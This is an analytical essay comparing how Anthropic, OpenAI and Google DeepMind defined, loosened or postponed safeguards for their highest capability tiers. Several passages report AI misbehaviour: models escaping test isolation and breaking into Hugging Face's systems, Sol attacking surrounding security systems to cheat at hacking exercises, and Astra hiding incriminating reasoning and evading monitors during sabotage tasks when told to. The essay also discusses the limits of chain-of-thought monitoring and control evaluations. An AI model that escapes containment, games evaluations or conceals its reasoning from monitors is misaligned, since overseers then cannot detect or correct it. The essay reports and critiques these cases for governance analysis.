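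Anthropic narrowed its promise about ASL-4. It wrote that it would add the ASL-4 capability thresholds to the policy and assess any model past an ASL-3 threshold against them before deploying it. Like the most modest of the 2023 wordings, this covered only abilities and tests, but the deadline was later. In 2023, Anthropic had said the tests would be ready before it trained a model beyond the ASL-3 alarm, and now they only had to be ready before it released one.

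Anthropic did not repeat the stronger statement from its 2023 launch announcement that it would write the ASL-4 safeguards before reaching ASL-3. It also dropped rule 2b, which required it to halt training near a level it had not yet defined and prepared for. In version 2.0, it specified a training pause only for models that needed ASL-3 security.

### Version 2.1 added the thresholds and dropped the promise

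Five months later, Anthropic published the missing thresholds. In the same revision, it dropped its commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations by the time it developed ASL-N models. Its reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so a rule about the next level would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

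| Version | What Anthropic promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests, and in the launch announcement the safeguards too | Before training beyond the ASL-3 alarm, or before reaching ASL-3 |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | ASL-4 capability thresholds, and an assessment against them | Before deploying a model past an ASL-3 threshold |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | A fresh look at all the thresholds, adding any that the new safeguards could not handle | At each upgrade of safeguards |
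| 2.1 (March 2025) | A description of the safeguards for each threshold | Before training or deploying a model that reaches that threshold |

The point about levels is fair. Under the new scheme, a model that could replace a junior researcher might need stronger security but no new protections against weapons misuse, so no single "next level" would describe it. But Anthropic could have dropped the levels and still kept a deadline, for instance by promising to have the tests and safeguards for the next threshold in each domain ready before any model passed the current one.

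The promise in the table's last row matters most for the unwritten safeguards. It amounts to a default halt, because Anthropic may not train a model that reaches a threshold until the company has described the safeguards. But Anthropic can usually confirm that a model has reached a threshold only by training and testing it, so it has to predict when the rule will apply. The rule also doesn't guarantee any time to prepare, since Anthropic could describe the safeguards one week and begin training the next if it could put them in place.

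That is a serious gap for security, which Anthropic had said in 2023 would need years of planning at ASL-4. Its own estimate of the pace of AI made the problem worse. It put growth in computation at about 4.2-fold a year, gains from better algorithms at a further 2.8-fold, and gains from improvements made after training at roughly 3-fold. Multiplied together, these give

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

or about 35-fold progress a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, two years of preparation would have to begin when models were still more than a thousand times weaker, measured in effective compute, than the model that needed the protection.

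### What existed for the higher thresholds

The numbering in version 2.1 is confusing because a threshold with a 4 in its name does not necessarily require ASL-4. The table shows what Anthropic had written for each threshold.

| Threshold | Ability | Security | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-4 | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4 expected, with details planned for a future update | ASL-4 expected, with details planned for a future update |
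| AI R&D-4 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3, already written | A case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| AI R&D-5 | Packs two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | At least ASL-4, to stop theft by states | A similar case expected |

The thresholds themselves were fairly specific. Anthropic defined CBRN-4 as the ability to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. For AI R&D-5, it calculated that two years of progress in one year would mean effective compute growing by a factor of about 35², or roughly 1,000.

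The safeguards were described in much less detail. ASL-4 security had a one-line aim, protection against state-level thieves, but no list of controls and no test of whether they were good enough. The ASL-4 Deployment Standard, which was supposed to stop a state weapons programme from misusing the model, had only a name. Readers had less information about the safeguards than in 2023, when Anthropic had at least sketched the monitoring, outside audits and security that ASL-4 might involve.

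AI R&D-4 was the best defined. Before training or deploying such a model, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them, using evidence about the model's abilities, alignment and monitoring. This requirement specifies what Anthropic has to argue but leaves the methods open. It sets no standard for the strength of the argument beyond "acceptable levels" of risk, and Anthropic's own executives would decide whether the argument succeeded.

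Anthropic's researchers had been working on arguments of this kind. In September 2024 Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher there, published The Checklist, an essay on what the company's safety work would need to achieve as AI approached and passed human ability. That November, the company's alignment researchers published Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The sketches outlined three ways to argue that a future model would not sabotage its developers. Researchers could examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception, show that their monitoring would catch a model that tried to cause harm, or argue that nothing in its training would have given it a motive to try.

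The sketches helped prepare for the kind of case that AI R&D-4 required, but they were exploratory and did not commit Anthropic to anything. They also dealt with misbehaviour by the model itself, whereas the largest gap in the policy concerned misuse by people.

### Activating ASL-3 and ruling out ASL-4

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 that February, the company noticed that future models would soon be near the weapons threshold and decided to prepare its next top model for ASL-3. So when it dropped its promise at the end of March, it had good reason to think the deadline was close.

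Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tests, and several outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model was past CBRN-3, the weapons threshold that requires ASL-3 safeguards. But it could no longer rule this out, so it applied those safeguards as a precaution and said it might remove them if further study showed they were unnecessary.

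The most important protection against misuse was a set of separate AI models that checked users' requests and Claude's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic added slower monitoring after the fact and paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get round all of a system's defences. To protect the weights, it adopted more than 100 new security controls. Employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and limits on outgoing network traffic made it harder to copy out such large files unnoticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the new safeguards blocked every harmful answer in a repeat of tests on biology-related requests.

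A company that defines a tier early gains by letting readers compare the finished safeguards with the plan, as they could with ASL-3. Anthropic outlined the tier in 2023 and in October 2024 published a detailed but non-binding plan that included the classifiers, the second-person approval and restrictions on unapproved software. It reported on the finished system seven months later. Readers could also check the policy's prediction that ASL-3 security would occupy 5 to 10 percent of employees. Anthropic gave the actual figure as 5.2 percent.

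The policy also required Anthropic to confirm that Claude Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. It could do this without knowing what ASL-4 involved, because it had to check whether the model had passed thresholds that were already defined. For weapons, Anthropic ran tests that included creative biology, short computational biology tasks and a round of expert probing aimed at ASL-4. For AI research, it gave the model tasks such as writing a new compiler, training a language model and teaching a simulated four-legged robot to move, and it surveyed staff who used the model. One internal team wrote up the findings and another criticised them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the decision.

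This is a legitimate way to rule out a tier. But if the finished model had turned out to be past CBRN-4, the company would have had no description of the safeguards for it. It would also have already broken its new rule, which was to describe those safeguards before training such a model.

### The dispute over whether Anthropic broke its word

On the day of the release, Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, accused it of reaching ASL-3 without defining ASL-4 and of quietly withdrawing the promise less than two months earlier. He drew on journalist Garrison Lovely's report for Obsolete. A company spokesperson had told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed him to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how ASLs worked.

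That answer does not fit the company's own documents. Anthropic changed the meaning of "ASL" in October 2024, but it also renewed its promise to publish thresholds for ASL-4. It announced only in March 2025 that it would not maintain the commitment, which suggests that it considered the commitment in force until then.

After Lovely published, Anthropic gave him a better answer by pointing out that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Hubinger, who by then headed Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, made the same point in reply to Samin. He called the charge false because the company had specified the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds and had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release. He speaks for himself, according to his profile, but he was well placed to know because his team was responsible for criticising the test findings. Samin apologised and retracted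 his claim, saying he now remembered the original commitment as being to define the thresholds, not the safeguards.

Samin may have conceded too much. Another commenter objected that a threshold means little without at least a general standard of protection, and asked where Anthropic had defined ASL-4 itself. Lovely pointed out that the CBRN-4 safeguards were still only planned, and that AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security. An Anthropic employee agreed that the terminology was confusing but said the company had not dropped ASL-4, because both thresholds would bring further protections. A critic replied that the only protection added at AI R&D-4 would be the case about misaligned goals. The policy would not require better defences against misuse or theft, even for a model that could replace a researcher.

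Whether Anthropic kept its word depends on which of its 2023 wordings one uses:

- **Define the ASL-4 capabilities.** Anthropic did this in March 2025, before it released an ASL-3 model.
- **Define warning-sign evaluations.** Anthropic ran such tests and reported on them, but did not set them out in the policy beforehand. Obsolete treated this as a shortfall, and under the original text it was one.
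- **Write the ASL-4 safeguards.** Anthropic did not do this, apart from the one-line aim for security.

Anthropic could also argue, but only weakly, that it never quite reached ASL-3, because it applied the safeguards only as a precaution. Since October 2024 its policy had required it to treat any model it could not clear as having passed the threshold, and the 2023 deadline depended on warning tests rather than proof of danger.

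Samin's claim that the company had made the change quietly is partly right. On its website, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates". It listed the new thresholds and the new commitment to reconsider them, but did not mention the most important change, the commitment it had dropped. Anthropic did state that decision plainly and give its reason in the change log on the last page of the policy, so it met its own rule that it would log every change. Lovely corrected his article to say that readers could find the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the website.

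Lovely also asked what a commitment was worth if the company could change it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy at any time and cited the procedure for changes, but the company's board had the final say. The policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

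### Loosening ASL-3 a week before using it

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard before the release. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made the change on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3.

Until then, Anthropic had promised to protect the weights against most threats from its own employees, excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, a term it defined by access rather than skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, even if they are an inexperienced engineer. ASL-3 still covers everyone else, whom Anthropic calls "basic" insiders, however skilled they are at hacking.

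Anthropic argued that the thresholds tied to ASL-3 did not require the wider protection. At CBRN-3, it was mainly worried about many people getting access to an unguarded model, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they would not affect the risk much. At AI R&D-4, the main danger was that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which generally doesn't require theft.

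The day after the release, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". He doubted that the change was as minor as its website suggested. Anthropic had not explained what counted as a system that processes model weights, or how many employees could get access to one, and he suspected the number might be large. Criminal hackers often break into an organisation by taking over an employee's account. He asked how Anthropic could be secure against the organised criminals whom ASL-3 was still supposed to stop if it was not secure against those employees.

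Greenblatt also disputed the reasoning about threats, arguing that a thief might want the model for commercial reasons and let it spread afterwards, and that one leaked copy could give many people the unguarded access that Anthropic feared. Anthropic itself wrote in the activation report that stolen weights would let attackers escape its monitoring and work with the model for as long as they liked. A less careful company or a hostile state that stole an automated researcher could speed up its own AI work. ASL-3 security would have to withstand such theft attempts until a model reached a threshold that called for ASL-4.

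The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic's controls met the new standard but not the old one. Greenblatt could not show this, and he offered innocent explanations. For example, the company might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. He thought the looser standard defensible for CBRN-3, and said that most rivals had made weaker commitments. The second-person approval applied to exactly the insiders Anthropic had excluded, and the company promised in its public announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, to keep improving its defences against them. But it assessed its controls only against version 2.2, so outsiders could not tell whether those controls would have satisfied version 2.1.

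Anthropic had begun lowering the security it planned for an automated researcher before May 2025. In October 2024, it required at least ASL-3 security at its AI research threshold and said it expected to need more, enough to stop theft by states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. It promised to settle the details once models could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. When it did so in March 2025, it kept the expectation of security against states only for a higher threshold, AI R&D-5, and settled on ASL-3 for a model that could replace a junior researcher. Six weeks later, it changed ASL-3 so that it no longer had to protect against theft by the employees best placed to steal such a model.

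## OpenAI's Critical tier: halt development until safeguards are specified

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches any of the three thresholds in its top tier, Critical, until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". The wording differs trivially between the three. OpenAI never promised to specify these safeguards by a particular point, but development is supposed to stop at the threshold if they are still missing. In August 2026 OpenAI found that it might have a model at that level, and had to decide what its rule meant in practice.

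### From remaining risk to specified safeguards

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, on 18 December 2023. Staff were to score each model, with and without its protections, as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several categories, including cybersecurity, persuasion and CBRN weapons. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, says they would repeat the tests at least every time effective compute doubled. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), OpenAI would deploy only models that scored Medium or below, and would "stop development on models if it can't reduce the risk below critical".

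Whether the beta required a halt therefore depended on the risk that remained after safeguards were applied. OpenAI could keep training a model with Critical hacking ability if it judged that its safeguards had brought the risk down to High. It did not have to list those safeguards in advance.

Version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, defines the levels by a model's capabilities alone. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in its operations. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said that the two remaining levels mapped to specific operational commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, regretted the loss of the lower levels in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. They had let him place models on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that a company should stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. Without them, outsiders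 have less warning that a model is approaching one of the remaining levels.

Under version 2's table of thresholds, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified the safeguards. Elsewhere, version 2 also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Someone who reads only the table could conclude that writing the safeguards down is enough to restart work. Anthropic's 2023 pause rule was clearer because it required the measures to be working before training resumed.

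Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force in December 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on the company's legal duties published in May 2026, says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the policy, but no replacement seems to have appeared.

### What OpenAI wrote for High

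| Area | High | Required at High | Critical | Required at Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | High-standard security; protection against misuse before release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without people | Halt until specified |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | The same, plus protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or attacks hardened targets in new ways given only a broad goal | Halt until specified |
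| AI self-improvement | Worth as much as a very good mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | High-standard security | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt until specified |

The safeguards for the High tier are less fixed than they appear in the table. OpenAI lists ways its staff could argue that a model is safe, such as that users cannot extract the dangerous ability, that monitors will catch them before they do much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. For each argument it suggests safeguards and ways to test them, such as training a deliberately hostile agent to see whether the monitors notice. It calls these suggestions illustrative and warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. The security controls are more definite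 and include multi-factor authentication and regular outside audits, but unlike the levels on RAND's scale, they are not tied to a class of attacker.

For the High tier, OpenAI mainly provides a standard and a list of possible safeguards. The standard is that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI applies the same standard at Critical and extends it to development, but it doesn't list possible safeguards or indicate how much stronger the protections would have to be.

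The self-improvement threshold may be met only after substantial further progress. OpenAI's lagging indicator is a sustained speed-up in model development, for example to four weeks per generation, compared with an implied 20 weeks or so at the 2024 pace. If that speed has to last three months before the threshold counts as met, OpenAI will have gone through about three generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, before it has to stop. The leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, should give earlier warning, but OpenAI did not explain how it would recognise one.

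### What a halt gives the developer reason to do

A default halt makes it expensive to leave the tier blank. Suppose that p is the chance of a model reaching Critical before the tier is ready, w the number of weeks it takes to write the tier, and c the cost of each idle week. The expected cost of waiting is then

p × w × c

A company that thinks it is close to the Critical tier, and that specifying the safeguards will be slow, should start early. But the time this takes depends on how demanding the specification has to be, and OpenAI set no minimum. If OpenAI can write an acceptable specification in three days, the halt delays development by only three days and gives it little reason to prepare.

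The company can also avoid a halt by finding that its model is not Critical. Words such as "many", "hardened" and "superhuman" leave room for argument, and OpenAI makes the finding by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not from test scores alone. A summary of the beta on the Effective Altruism Forum expressed hope that the final version would have lower thresholds. A later critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, expressed moderate concern about the revised thresholds, especially for cyber, and said that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

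The same people make both decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the tests and safeguards and makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. OpenAI states that its leadership can act without the group, and the leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Policy changes go through the same process. The chief executive can therefore end a halt by finding that the model falls short of Critical, accepting a specification of the safeguards, or changing the rule. A board committee oversees these decisions and the board can reverse any of them, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

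In *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, about the beta version, Mowshowitz proposed that all four groups involved in a decision should have to approve a risky deployment or further training, and that each should have a button to stop everything in an emergency. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise on but not veto.

### If a competitor goes first

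OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This clause covers the level of safeguards and doesn't mention the halt. But the halt ends once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the clause would let OpenAI lower that standard to slightly above a careless rival's. Specifying the safeguards, otherwise a hard research problem, could then become an easy writing task. The condition about overall risk gives less protection than it seems to, because a second dangerous model adds less risk once the first has been released. The condition should protect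 better against a model that might misbehave on its own, since a rival's recklessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about the first model to reach Critical, so nobody has yet seen how the company would use it.

### Astra

OpenAI already had experience with the lower threshold, High. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it set out the extra safeguards and testing it was preparing. In February 2026 it deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. It later rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High too, and a model called Astra followed.

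| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra; paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
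| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the designation was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a web page. It also built a similar attack on an operating system. In a separate test based on 20 recent flaws in browser software, it found two more that nobody had reported.

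OpenAI reached its provisional judgment on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its prompt publication counts against the fear that a default halt would lead a developer to deny an obvious finding.

It is less clear whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. On 7 August it listed the kinds of control it was introducing for Astra, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the weights and monitoring of all the model's work as an agent. It paused only the work that did not meet them. If that list counts as specifying safeguards, the default halt ended almost as soon as it began. Otherwise, OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra altogether, but it continued some training and testing.

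OpenAI's best defence is that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical, and had not found that it was. But by the time it made that finding, it had restarted its large run and published a section on the safeguards that Critical models require. OpenAI therefore never officially had a Critical model while the safeguards for that tier were undefined. A developer that controls when it announces both the finding and the safeguards can always avoid that overlap, even in good faith.

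The longest pause had another cause. That summer, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI models other than Astra got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. But in September the company linked the two-week pause specifically to the break-in, which may have done more to stop training than the threshold did.

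The break-in also exposed a weakness in any rule that takes effect only once a company notices what its models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The halt did not lead OpenAI to specify the Critical safeguards early. In April 2025, it said it expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical, and sixteen months later it was still promising to do so. OpenAI says it "defined and started implementing" the stronger security requirements for its research in the weeks after the break-in.

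### The safeguards OpenAI accepted

*Path to Astra* is the closest OpenAI has come to specifying safeguards for its Critical tier. For cybersecurity, OpenAI says that safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. A misaligned model could also do harm without a malicious user, so OpenAI also requires a very high standard of alignment and systems that quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions. These requirements apply during development as well as after release.

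OpenAI could fail this standard, but the standard includes no number for how reliable "robustly" has to be. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, and other layers of defence are supposed to catch what the model lets through. Whether the remaining 8.5 percent is acceptable at Critical depends on how well those layers work, and OpenAI had not committed to an answer before it saw the results.

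The evidence on misbehaviour is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Monitoring was one of the protections OpenAI relied on for Critical, and Astra was the first model that needed it. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that Astra did this under instruction, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in ordinary tests.

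OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computation as the work being monitored. If monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) pointed out that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing flaws.

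OpenAI has since moved towards rules for training in general. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It treated full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

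OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November, with protections for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training environments with no internet connection, where work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has gone online. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These commitments are specific and address containment, which had failed at Hugging Face. But OpenAI organized them by these three stages rather than by capability threshold, and they look more like a general code of practice than the missing Critical entries for biology and self-improvement.

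### Limits that move

OpenAI's leaders had meanwhile begun to doubt that a company could hold back alone. In September, chief executive Sam Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The following month, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI promised proposals for "pacing the frontier".

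On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and as people became more capable, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. If every leading lab accepted the same limits, none would need a clause for rivals that ignore them.

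OpenAI has again left the safeguards for later. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not settled the exact threshold or what a developer must do to pass. Monitoring is a sensible place to start, given the results for Astra, but nobody can say whether Astra would have passed without a set threshold.

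OpenAI was more specific about how to measure progress. It proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where N is the number of words or word fragments in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the one that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. The measure is cheap and works on any text, so labs could compare models without agreeing on a list of dangerous abilities.

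A limit based on perplexity alone would be easy to evade. A lab close to the limit could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of text, and the other tests would have to detect the change. In August, OpenAI had named frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work, because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems.

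## Google DeepMind's highest levels: security named, other safeguards left to research

Google DeepMind has defined more of the safeguards for its top levels than OpenAI has, but it has no firm rule to halt development while the rest are undefined. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds, which the company calls *critical capability levels*. For most of them, the framework recommends a level of security against theft and leaves the other safeguards to a review process. For the level covering models that could undermine human control even while someone monitored them, the framework offered only a plan to do research, and the company removed that level in April 2026.

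| Ability | May 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with weapons of mass destruction or severe cyberattacks | Nothing assigned | SL2; review before general release | SL2; review before external release | SL2 with additions; review before external release |
| Substantially speeding up AI research | Nothing assigned | SL3; review before general release | SL3; review also before large-scale internal use | SL3; review also before high-risk internal use |
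| Fully automating AI research | Nothing assigned | SL4; same review | SL4; same review | SL4; same review |
| Undermining human control if nobody monitors the model | No level | Monitoring of written reasoning | The same, as an illustration | Risk assessment, with monitoring if needed |
| Undermining human control despite monitoring | No level | Research aim | Research aim | Level removed |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, described five levels of security and four levels of protection for deployed models. It did not specify which levels a given dangerous ability would require. The highest deployment level would prevent anyone from accessing the dangerous ability, and Google DeepMind called the technical options for this "an open research problem".

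Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) matched security levels to capability levels. It also replaced the deployment levels with a single process in which staff develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which a corporate body must approve before general release. Google DeepMind argued that this process extends naturally to abilities that nobody should be able to access. That may be so, but a process for reviewing safeguards does not supply them, and the new version omitted the earlier warning that the strongest ones did not exist.

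*Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the newest on Google DeepMind's list of versions, contains the company's plainest statement in favour of waiting. The company says it cannot always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so the specific safeguards "may be determined when a T/CCL is reached". (A TCL, or tracked capability level, is a lower threshold than a CCL, introduced in this version for harm that is significant but not severe.)

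### How firm the security levels are

The strictest recommendation, SL4, applies to a model that could do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Anyone with a stolen copy and enough computing power might quickly build far more capable systems with it. Google DeepMind therefore recommends exceptional security, even if it substantially hinders innovation.

But this is only a recommendation, and it refers to the goals of RAND's levels, not to RAND's lists of controls. The company also says that the whole field must adopt SL4 for it to do much good. Since Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), the company has allowed itself to accept a lower level if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Unlike OpenAI's clause about careless rivals, Google's requires neither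 a public announcement nor safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Some thresholds have become vaguer over the same period. In 2024, the company's example for the threshold on speeding up AI research was a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 the example was a doubling of overall progress, and by September the company had removed the number.

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had a level for models that could help a PhD-level expert develop new biological threats. Later versions dropped that level and cover only help for people with low or medium resources, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote higher weapons thresholds. Because Google no longer names a level for expert help, it has no safeguards for that danger left to define.

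### Where monitoring stops working

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. In February 2025, Google DeepMind proposed using this to guard against models that deliberately undermine human control. It set two levels of what it called instrumental reasoning:

- **Level 1.** The model knows enough about its situation, and is good enough at getting round basic oversight, that without further safeguards the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. An automated monitor would read the model's reasoning during high-stakes work and look for signs of this.
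- **Level 2.** The company cannot rule it out even when it monitors the model's reasoning and other outputs. The entry for safeguards reads "Future work", followed by a sentence saying that research is under way.

Google left safeguards other than security undefined at Level 2 because of how it defined that level. The company can first argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to undermine control. Once that is no longer true, the company can argue that its monitor would catch the model. It would support this with a *control evaluation*, in which a red team tests whether the safeguards would hold against a model trying to cause harm. A model reaches Level 2 when neither argument works.

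A better monitor therefore cannot serve as the missing safeguard, because a model that the monitor can catch is still at Level 1. Google would need a different kind of protection, such as a reliable way to read a model's intentions from its internal workings, or limits on the model's access that work even if the model is hostile.

This is one of the more defensible gaps in the policies, because Google DeepMind explained what would fail and how it would detect the failure, and did not claim to have a replacement. But a model that reached Level 2 would lose the protection that had made it acceptable at Level 1, so this is a bad place to have no plan. Google DeepMind said that developers should show that the risk is low enough for safe deployment even if the model is trying to undermine control. Neither of the available arguments for this would hold for a Level 2 model, which implies that nobody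 should deploy it. The company could have made that a rule without solving the research problem first.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind made its section on misalignment less binding. It labelled its approach "illustrative only" and set no conditions for accepting the risk. It also described monitoring as one possible mitigation, having previously called it an effective one.

The 2026 version is stricter in one way, because Google DeepMind made Level 1 a tracked capability level and set conditions for releasing a model at that level or using it internally for high-risk work. Either the remaining risk must be acceptable, or the model must be very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. The company will add safeguards such as monitoring if it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable without them.

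Google removed Level 2 without mentioning it in the list of changes. The general risk assessment would still cover a model whose reasoning nobody could monitor, so such a model is formally subject to more testing than it was in 2025. But readers now have to infer that Google has no safeguards for such a model, which was clear from the earlier versions.

### How near that point is

Google tests for the first level with exercises from *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025). In one, a setting limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model can finish its task only by noticing the limit and changing its own configuration. In another, the model works in customer support and scores best by breaking rules when an inspector is unlikely to notice. A model that fails such tests is very unlikely to be able to scheme successfully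 in real use.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro, its leading model in November 2025. The model solved 3 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 1 of 4 on stealth, so the company concluded that it was below Level 1 and therefore also below Level 2, which is strictly higher. The company also checked the model's written reasoning and found 99.98 percent of transcripts comprehensible.

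Readable reasoning is necessary for this kind of monitoring but not sufficient. A model might write clear sentences but leave out the part that matters, or solve the problem without writing anything down. Google DeepMind warned that the readability of a model's reasoning may be fragile. OpenAI's Astra, released ten months later, was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

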